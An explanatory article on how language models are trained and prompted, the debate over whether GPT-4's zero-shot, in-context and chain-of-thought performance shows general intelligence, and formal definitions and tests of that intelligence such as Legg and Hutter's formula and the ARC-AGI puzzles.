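# Zero-shot reasoning, in-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting as evidence of general intelligence in language models

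## How language models are trained and prompted

Large language models are computer programs that continue a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Between 2020 and 2022 researchers found that the larger models could do many tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them. An instruction alone was often enough, which is called zero-shot reasoning when the task takes some thought. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt, the text a user gives the model, tended to improve the result, an effect known as in-context learning. The models did far better on problems with several steps if they wrote the steps out before answering, and getting them to do so is called chain-of-thought prompting. Some researchers, most prominently a Microsoft team writing about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, took this performance as an early sign of general intelligence, meaning competence across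 many kinds of task, including new ones. Critics answered that the models could be matching patterns in training text that outsiders could not inspect, so much of the disagreement is about what happens in training.

### From text to model

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. One standard method, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but cuts the name of the Dutch city Leiden into "Lei" and "den". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

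$$P(w_1,\dots,w_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1};\Theta)$$

Here each *w* is a token and Θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Anything the model has already written, such as a half-finished calculation, therefore becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

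Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts Θ to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Training datasets have grown a great deal since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect, which is unusual. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3, yet its initial pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, about eighteen times as many. Pretraining and its two short follow-up stages took 47 of the roughly 56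 days of training.

In one of those follow-up stages, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. A model can therefore have been trained on a lot of step-by-step problem solving before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

That later training exists because continuing a text and doing what a user asks are different things. A purely pretrained model that receives a question might go on with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the remedy that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, in three steps:

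1. Hired contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained the model further on these demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts).
2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs of the model, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer (33,000 prompts).
3. The language model then produced responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the parameters towards responses with higher scores (31,000 prompts). Learning from scores in this way, without a model answer to copy, is reinforcement learning.

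The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This doesn't show that the smaller model was more capable, because people will prefer a small model that answers the question to a large one that doesn't. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no solved examples, but the model may have been trained on many similar tasks. For InstructGPT's training, the contractors wrote both plain instructions and instructions with several worked examples.

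Once a model is in use, its parameters stay fixed. As van Duijn and colleagues stress, a model retains nothing from one call to the next, and a chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because the software around it adds the earlier exchanges to each new prompt. So the prompt has to contain everything specific to the task.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only an instruction in ordinary language. In the few-shot condition, it also received as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They called the whole approach in-context learning, and *Dive into Deep Learning* also uses the term for the zero-shot case. For this dispute, it is more useful to define in-context learning narrowly, as doing a task better because of the examples in the prompt, with the model's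 parameters unchanged.

### One problem, four prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in natural language, that lead to the final answer. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. The paper presents this problem after a solved example, once with the steps included in the example and once without. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added a fourth type of prompt to the three already in use and tested all four on one InstructGPT model, scoring each by the percentage of problems solved in two collections of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K. The table shows the apple problem in each format. Its few-shot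 prompts have one solved example, while those used for the scores had eight.

| Prompt | What the model receives | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple problem, then an opening such as "The answer is" | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot | A solved problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the answer is 11. Then the apple problem | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Few-shot with written steps | The same tennis problem, solved at length: he began with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Then the apple problem | 93.0 | 48.7 |
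| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | The apple problem, then that sentence | 78.7 | 40.7 |

In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model answered 27 when given the plain few-shot prompt. When the example in the prompt included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

The two few-shot prompts contain the same tennis problem and the same final answer. The plain prompt shows the kind of question to expect and what an answer looks like, and the model then has to produce the number immediately. The longer prompt also shows the steps that lead to the answer, and the model continues in the style of the preceding text, so it writes out its own steps. By the time it reaches the final answer, it has already written 23 − 20 = 3 and has only a small sum left to do.

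The prompt "Let's think step by step" gives the model no example or method and does not mention the subject of the question. Kojima and colleagues used it unchanged on twelve sets of questions, from word problems to tracking shuffled objects. They ran the model twice on each question, first to write the reasoning and then to obtain the answer. The second prompt included the reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

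In the same experiment, going from two plain examples to eight made almost no difference (33.7 against 33.8 on MultiArith, and 15.6 both times on GSM8K). Scores rose when the prompt got the model to write out steps, whatever method it used, and worked examples raised them somewhat further. The few-shot figures come from single runs, so small gaps between them mean little, but the difference between 17.7 and 78.7 is large. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, also improved, from 25.5 to 66.1 on MultiArith, when the researchers added the sentence.

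### Reasoning models

Models from 2020 to 2023 generally needed a chain-of-thought prompt before they would work through a hard problem at length. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering without being prompted to, because their developers have trained them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for separating its reasoning from the answer, and it had no human-written solutions to imitate. During the run, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer.

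The Allen Institute's models show a similar contrast. Ettinger and colleagues report 80.6% on AIME 2024 for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 4.6% for the institute's earlier instruction-following model of the same size. This comparison is less controlled than DeepSeek's because the pretraining also changed. For reasoning models like these, the difference between the first and last rows of the table has mostly disappeared, because a question alone now prompts the steps that users once had to request.

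### What the scores can and cannot be compared with

A model's training distribution is the range of material it was trained on and how often each kind appears. Two-digit addition, for example, is common in ordinary text, while addition in base 9 is rare. Material outside that range is out of distribution, though it can be hard to establish that anything is outside it when the training data includes trillions of tokens from the web.

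A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems written by people. Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. GPT-3 solved about 15% of GSM8K, but by May 2026 *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) was treating problems of this type as saturated, with failures so rare that measuring their frequency had become a research problem.

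Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlap in GPT-3's data and found that it had little effect on most of their results. They withheld the few scores it might have inflated or marked them with an asterisk. Such a search requires access to the training data, and commercial developers often do not disclose their sources. Outsiders must then infer contamination from how a model behaves, or write new questions and keep them private.

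### The question in dispute

Suppose a model answers 9. It may have worked out what happens to the apples, in which case it would do equally well on a problem unlike any in its training data. Or it may have met thousands of stories in which someone starts with a number of things, uses some and buys more, and be reproducing the usual sequence of operations with new numbers. Critics call this second possibility pattern matching, meaning that the model answers by similarity to training material, so its success depends on how familiar the problem looks.

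Kojima and colleagues conceded that little was public about the training data, but argued that large gains across several models, on both arithmetic and non-arithmetic tasks, made mere memorising unlikely and pointed to a general capability for multi-step reasoning. This is a good argument against the idea that the model had simply stored the answers to MultiArith, since it should not then have needed to write out steps to retrieve them. The argument is weaker if the model has stored procedures, because text on the web also includes worked solutions, and a prompt asking for step-by-step work could cue the model to recall them.

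A theoretical account by Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, shows how hard the two readings can be to separate. They assume that every training document arises from some hidden task, and prove results about a model trained on such documents. On this account, examples in the prompt help by making the user's intended task clearer, and written steps help by splitting a hard problem into simpler ones that the model already mastered in pretraining. One could fairly describe this as recombining familiar pieces, though one could say the same of a good deal of human problem solving.

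Single answers do not settle the matter either. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reproduces three model outputs for a problem about a juggler with 928 balls, three quarters of them golf balls and seven eighths of those blue. All three reach the correct last step, 696 × 7/8, but only one correctly gets 609, while the other two get 612. Defenders of the models will see the errors as multiplication slips after sound reasoning, while critics will attribute them to unfamiliar numbers in a familiar template.

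Brown and colleagues noted that they used their terms without taking a position on whether a model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from training. Later arguments about GPT-4 and its successors extend this question to whether success under these prompts shows a general ability to reason or skill at matching familiar patterns.

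## The 2023 assessment of GPT-4 and its critics

In 2022 some researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, began using GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. A group led by the machine-learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck studied the model for several months and in March 2023 published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The group judged GPT-4's performance across a wide range of tasks "strikingly close to human-level performance" and thought one could reasonably regard the model as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system" (quoted in Fox Business, *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*). No major technology company had published such a claim before.

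### Why the team set its own tasks

Bubeck explained the team's method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month the paper came out. Machine learning had advanced for decades by beating benchmarks, but he thought GPT-4 had made them nearly irrelevant. He did not know exactly what was in its training data, which might have included the benchmarks themselves. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from Google. Its makers had hidden an identifying code in the files to help check whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the training data included all of BIG-bench. Reproducing the code shows only that the data included some text containing it, not that GPT-4 had memorised every question, but a high score would have meant little either way.

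Bubeck also thought the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and he distrusted tests written for people. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that offered it. Bubeck said it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4, because interviewers take for granted abilities that any human candidate has. For example, they don't check whether a candidate can remember the previous day's work, which GPT-4 could not do.

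Benchmarks were also hard to apply to open-ended tasks. A benchmark can compare a model's favourable film review with one that a person wrote, but the comparison doesn't show whether a different review is better or worse. Bubeck preferred to ask creative, difficult questions whose answers he could not find online, and then to keep talking to the model. He pointed out that search engines also answer hard questions, and nobody calls them intelligent. He wanted to know whether GPT-4 could explain and inspect its own answers and hold a discussion.

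A newly made-up question is much less likely to be in the training data. But it has no answer key and no record of how other systems did on it, so the assessment depends heavily on the judgement of the person asking.

### The unicorn and other tasks

The team began with mathematical puzzles and the analysis of poems, and each time Bubeck wondered whether the answer was somewhere on the internet. He changed his mind after seeing a drawing that GPT-4 made in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code. People mostly use TikZ to put diagrams into mathematical documents. A TikZ program gives the position, size and colour of each shape, so anyone who writes one for an animal has to work out where the legs and head go before seeing the result. Bubeck's three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, and one night he woke up, opened his laptop and asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ.

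The drawing was abstract and far from perfect, but it had the horn, the tail and the other parts of a unicorn. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 could not have copied it, because there was no TikZ unicorn online. "Who would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language?" he asked in the Microsoft Research interview, adding that further experiments had confirmed this. A *New York Times* report, syndicated in the Deccan Herald as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, describes one follow-up test. The researchers deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and it did.

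The second test is more informative. A model that had only memorized a drawing could reproduce it, but to replace a missing horn, GPT-4 had to identify which of the remaining shapes formed the head and find coordinates that put the horn on top. Together the two tests make it hard to believe that GPT-4 was reproducing a complete program from memory. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it combined pieces of its training data, which could easily have included written descriptions of unicorns and TikZ code for other figures. Bubeck went further and concluded that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn. He contrasted it with earlier programs that labelled photographs of cats and dogs. A tiny change to a photograph could completely alter their answer, which researchers took as a sign that those programs had never grasped what a cat or a dog was.

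In another task, the team asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with gaps between them, and resting the laptop on the eggs to make a flat, rigid platform for the next layer. The answer startled the researchers because the puzzle seemed to need an intuitive sense of how objects behave, and GPT-4 had never handled any. According to Deccan Herald, some of their critics replied that general intelligence requires that kind of familiarity with the physical world.

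The team also asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for US president. Proofs about the primes have been in textbooks for centuries and the web is full of rhyming verse, so only the combination was new in the first task. The same is true to some degree of the unicorn and the letter. Whether GPT-4 faced "new" tasks therefore depends on whether new combinations of familiar things count.

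### The argument in steps

The team's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tasks were new to GPT-4, so it could not have copied the solutions from its training data.
2. The tasks were varied, and drew on fields as far apart as mathematics, programming, medicine and law.
3. The best explanation of success on tasks that are both new and varied is a general ability.
4. GPT-4 therefore has an early form of general intelligence.

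The argument also assumes that GPT-4 succeeded, but whether a drawing or a letter succeeds is a matter of opinion. Few people would deny the second premise, but someone who accepts the first two can still reject the third, because GPT-4 might have a great many separate skills, each learned from a different part of the training text, and no general ability behind them.

Bubeck answered this with a hypothesis about training. His group had trained one small network only on systems of linear equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. When the training equations had three variables, the first network could solve new ones with three but not four or five, while the second could solve those too. He dismissed the idea that it had learned the method from Wikipedia's article on linear equations. In his view, the variety of the data had forced the network to find more general principles.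 He suspected that something similar had happened to GPT-4 on a much larger scale, and that becoming intelligent was the only way for it to make sense of such varied text. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years, perhaps decades, working out whether it was correct. The experiment does show that unrelated text can extend a skill beyond the cases in training, but the extension from three variables to five is modest, and Bubeck's inference from it to intelligence is conjecture.

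Psychologists would want a different kind of evidence for the third premise. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to their number. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and the term originally referred to whatever explains this pattern. The pattern only appears across many test-takers, so no list of a single model's abilities can reveal it.

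### The limits that Bubeck conceded

In the same interview, Bubeck described GPT-4's intelligence as very unlike a person's. It could solve olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make a schoolchild's mistake in adding two numbers. He thought its most serious weakness in mathematics was that it could not plan ahead, and he illustrated this with the task of changing a single digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changes in a specified way.

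The expression 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 equals 21 + 567 = 588, so reaching a target of 615 requires adding 27. Raising the 3 by one adds 7, and raising the 7 by one adds 3. Raising the factor 21 by one adds 27, and raising the factor 27 by one adds 21. Changing their tens digits moves the total in steps of 270 and 210. Of these changes, only turning 21 into 22 adds exactly 27. Trial and error would also find this solution, but either method requires doing the work before giving the answer.

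According to Bubeck, GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random before checking whether it worked, then tried it and failed. It would then go on making mistakes to justify the first one, so that, as Bubeck put it, "the failure becomes part of its truth". Because a model continues its own earlier text, the most likely continuation of a confident statement is often more text supporting it.

Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 showed what looks like the opposite behaviour. The reporter asked it for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter, then asked which words on the list, if any, broke the rule. Even when all ten were right, GPT-4 often apologised and gave several wrong answers to the follow-up. Models work with tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling puzzles hard for them and may explain a wrong word on the list,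 but not an apology for a correct one. A question about mistakes makes an apology a likely next sentence, so here too the model seems to have followed the preceding text rather than the facts.

Bubeck noted that GPT-4 did a little better at arithmetic when he had it print every step, and that many of its errors came from skipping one. Reasoning models write out their steps at length, and can try and discard several digits before giving an answer. His example is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, though it is good evidence about GPT-4 in 2023.

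He also conceded that GPT-4 made things up. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave the wrong gate. It also could not produce new knowledge, such as a proof of an unproved theorem. Bubeck thought producing new knowledge would unambiguously demonstrate intelligence, and he imagined a successor giving a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time.

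Bubeck considered memory and learning GPT-4's most important gaps. A user could invent a software tool, describe it in the prompt and have GPT-4 use it correctly straight away, but would have to explain it again the next day. Bubeck and his interviewer called GPT-4 "agi" in lower case because it lacked these two abilities, and he thought it would qualify as "AGI" in capitals if it had them. He refused to require an intelligent system to cope with every environment or always act optimally, because people do neither.

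### Undisclosed data and the word "early"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large claims about language models, responded the day after the paper appeared. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, he called it a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint was that OpenAI had revealed nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training data, so outsiders could not test the central claim. He wrote that he did not expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but that he would not give the company scientific credit for an advance nobody could examine.

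Bubeck had started with the same worry, so he looked for tasks so odd that the training data was unlikely to contain them. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a finished drawing of the unicorn, but less so for the material GPT-4 could have adapted, because without the data nobody can say how many similar drawings, or programs for making them, it had processed. But Marcus overstated the point when he wrote that the claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". Researchers can change a familiar task so that the remembered answer no longer works and see whether the model still succeeds. They can also run experiments on models with open training data, such as Olmo 3, though the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

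Ernie Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus had consulted, raised a related objection. He told Marcus that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a test stays new only until somebody types it into the system. This does little to weaken the evidence from the original unicorn, which GPT-4 drew before the paper had made TikZ unicorns famous, but it does affect repeats of the experiment on later models.

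Outside researchers could not repeat the assessment on the model Bubeck's team had used, an early version that OpenAI had not yet tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, so, as Deccan Herald reported, outside experts could not verify the paper's claims. If a critic found that the public GPT-4 failed at a task, the team could reply that their version might have succeeded, and no outsider could show otherwise. This is a more serious problem than the secrecy about data, because it prevents outsiders from checking even what GPT-4 did.

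The word "early" also bothered Marcus, who asked whether a calculator, the 1960s chatbot Eliza or Siri would count as an early and incomplete AGI. A calculator would not, because it does one kind of thing and the paper's argument depends on variety. Siri is harder to rule out, because it handles a range of requests and the argument includes no threshold of variety or novelty at which a system starts to count. Bubeck did say that GPT-4 would need memory and learning to become a complete AGI, but he never said what made it an early one. The two men hardly differed on GPT-4's failings. Marcus listed made-up facts, unreliability and poor planning, all of which Bubeck had conceded.

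### Selected examples

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that the paper describes its own approach as subjective and informal, and admits that it might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation.

An informal approach leaves room for selection, even when everybody is honest. A team that tries tasks for months and writes up the most striking ones will produce a striking paper, but readers can't work out a success rate because they don't know how many attempts there were. Bubeck gave only a loose estimate of how many things GPT-4 could do that he had thought it couldn't: "many of them—if not most of them".

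How much this matters depends on the claim. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that GPT-4 can only repeat text it has seen, however many other drawings went wrong. The unicorn may well be such a counterexample. But the claim of general intelligence concerns breadth, which depends on how often a system succeeds across tasks that nobody picked for their results. Judging a language model from a few successes is especially risky because a small change in wording can turn a good result into a bad one, whereas a person who does well on one test will usually do well on a similar one.

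"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" included failures as well as successes, and Wired called the researchers candid about GPT-4's inability to do all human work. A reader would not have concluded from the paper that the model was reliable. But the team also chose which failures to show, so these examples don't establish how often GPT-4 succeeded.

### The 1994 definition

The paper started from a definition of intelligence that was itself problematic. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* traces the definition to "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 public statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that it wrongly describes as a paper by 52 well-known psychologists. The signatories included an ecologist and an anthropologist. The educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement and invited 131 researchers to sign; 52 agreed, 48 declined and 31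 did not answer. The statement defended *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book of the same year, including the book's claims about race and IQ, which mainstream scientists now regard as discredited.

According to Live Science's *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, the citation appeared in an earlier version of the Microsoft paper. The article objects that the later version's preliminary definition cites nothing from psychology or cognitive neuroscience, and that the paper gives no well-sourced account of what general intelligence consists of.

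The definition's origin has no bearing on what GPT-4 can do, but its content matters. The 1994 statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. By Bubeck's own account, GPT-4 could not plan, and it retained nothing between sessions. Two of the seven abilities were therefore missing or badly impaired, and a third, learning quickly, lasted only as long as the conversation. A strict reader could have used the same definition to argue that GPT-4 was not intelligent at all. Bubeck did not rely heavily on the definition in the Microsoft Research interview, where he said that intelligence was very hard to define and that "we recognize it when we see it". He hoped that studying a second, very different example would help people define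 it.

### The argument since 2024

In December 2024 Bubeck debated Tom McCoy of Yale University at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The event's title, "Sparks versus embers", referred to the Microsoft paper and to *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy and colleagues had found that GPT-4's accuracy on simple tasks varied with how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. In a separate talk at the same workshop, *Understanding the abilities of AI systems*, McCoy (2024) described the choice as one between shallow heuristics and deeper abstractions. He argued that the only way to decide is to consider what a model was trained on and then ask whether and how its abilities go beyond that.

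Applying McCoy's approach to the unicorn would mean finding out how much TikZ code for animals is on the web, and whether the drawings get worse for a creature that people seldom describe or draw. Bubeck asked whether a TikZ unicorn already existed, whereas McCoy's approach treats familiarity as a matter of degree, so it is better suited to tasks that combine familiar things in a new way.

Bubeck had moved to OpenAI by March 2025, when he debated the linguist Emily Bender, co-author of the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises the exchange. Bender argued that models learn only the form of words, and that a chatbot's output makes sense because readers give it meaning. She considered it an extraordinary claim that such a system understands, and said the data needed to check it must not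 be hidden. Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He said that benchmarks could not show it, and that people had to judge by interacting with the system and seeing how deep it could go. He suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them to understand something, and ended by calling language models both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting.

Bubeck's suggestion that understanding is in the eye of the beholder partly retreated from his 2023 statement that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn", a claim about the model that could be false. If understanding depends on the observer, Bender and Bubeck can disagree about the same drawing and both be right, so the drawing is no longer evidence for either of them. Bubeck still called AGI only plausible, while a 2026 commentary in *Nature* argued that generally intelligent systems already exist,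 as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported.

More recently, Bubeck has returned to evidence that other people can check. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports on a podcast in which he and his colleague Ernest Ryu presented mathematics as the key test. A proof can take days or years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake ruins it, so a system that produces long proofs must find and correct its own errors. Bubeck had said GPT-4 lacked this ability when it defended its choice of digit. He now measures progress in "AGI time", meaning how long a stretch of a student's thinking a model can reproduce. He estimated that this had grown in two years from minutes to days or even a week.

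The same podcast covered an embarrassment that bears on the first premise. Bubeck had announced on Twitter that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten problems listed as open in the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers took this to mean new proofs, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected publicly. Most of the solutions had come from deep searches of the existing literature. Specialists in a field that records its results carefully had therefore listed problems as open when the answers were already in print. Bubeck had much weaker grounds for his confidence that nobody had ever drawn a unicorn in TikZ. According to The Decoder, he has since said that OpenAI's models have produced more than ten new solutions that merit publication in academic journals. He regards them as a step from recombining existing knowledge to creating new mathematics, though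 the podcast did not settle whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with a little reasoning added.

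## What would count as general intelligence

The dispute over GPT-4 began with a definition that lists abilities, such as planning and learning quickly, but gives no way to measure them and no threshold a system must reach. Four other definitions are more exact. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define general intelligence as success across many environments, and François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Psychologists look for a general factor behind the correlations between people's test scores. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a profile of human abilities. A correct zero-shot answer can be useful evidence under one of these definitions but almost useless under another.

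### Success across environments

In 2007 Legg and Hutter, two AI theorists, published a formula for how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
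- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
- 2 to the power −*K*(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.
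- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Adding up the weighted rewards over all of them gives Υ, the agent's intelligence.

A chess program scores well at chess, which adds one small term to this sum, and it scores very little in other environments. To reach a high total, an agent must do reasonably well in almost all environments, especially simple ones, because they carry the most weight. It does not have to be perfect in any of them. The formula does not set a total above which an agent counts as "general".

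Nobody can calculate Υ, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. Any real test therefore covers only a small sample of the environments in the sum, and people choose which ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree that general intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments, but deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without arbitrary choices. They note that people would fail at nearly all their plans in the deep sea or in interstellar space, so human success also depends on which environments one counts. Legg and Hutter do have a principle for choosing weights, but the weights are still partly arbitrary because they depend on the programming language.

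On this definition, a zero-shot answer gives the reward in one very short environment, a single question and reply. Bubeck's varied tasks covered more of the sum, but only a part that interests people. In-context learning matters more because the agent enters each environment without knowing its rules, and a model with fixed parameters can learn them only through its prompt. A chain of thought raises the score only if it leads to better actions. The formula doesn't penalize computation, so a model could think for a year before each action without lowering its score.

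### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill was the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. A simplified version of his formula, averaged over a range of tasks, is:

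$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test cases differ from anything in that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

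A zero-shot score measures skill, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account how much experience went into acquiring that skill and how hard the generalisation was. Nobody can determine either without the training data, so GPT-4's successes provide very little evidence about its intelligence in this sense. In-context learning is much closer to what Chollet meant, provided that the model first encounters the rule in the prompt's examples.

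Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1, to meet that condition. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the latest version of the test, the puzzles assume only simple geometry and basic notions such as that of an object. The small puzzle below is in the same style, with numbers for colours and dots for black cells.

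```
   Example 1              Example 2              Test
in         out         in         out         in         out
. . . .    . . . .     3 . . .    . . . .     . . . 4       ?
. 5 5 .    . 2 2 .     . . . 5    . . . 3     7 7 . .
. 5 . .    . 2 . .     . . 5 5    . . 3 3     . 7 . .
. . . 2    . . . .     . . . .    . . . .     . . . .
```

In the first example the 5s turn into 2s, and in the second they turn into 3s. Both times, the new colour is that of the lone cell, which disappears. The rule has to be about objects: the larger shape takes the colour of the lone cell, whatever colour the shape was before. A solver who only repaints 5s will get stuck on the test grid, which has none. In the correct answer, the three 7s become 4s and the top right cell becomes black.

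This is a few-shot prompt with two solved examples. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much.

### Results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of a private set by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a December 2024 statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In the same statement, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet thought it showed an ability to adapt to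 new tasks that no earlier GPT model had.

*ARC-AGI-3* credits the jump to reasoning during the test, and reports that the newest models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. On Chollet's definition, this is striking evidence for chain of thought, because scaling up pretraining had achieved so little on the same puzzles. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), reports that the cost per puzzle then fell from about $4,500 for o3 to $12 for GPT-5.2 a year later, though much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

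ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. It was a small model, trained on synthetic puzzles, that kept adjusting its parameters during the test, so it was not doing in-context learning in the narrow sense. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on the private puzzles, and that the best reached 91.25%.

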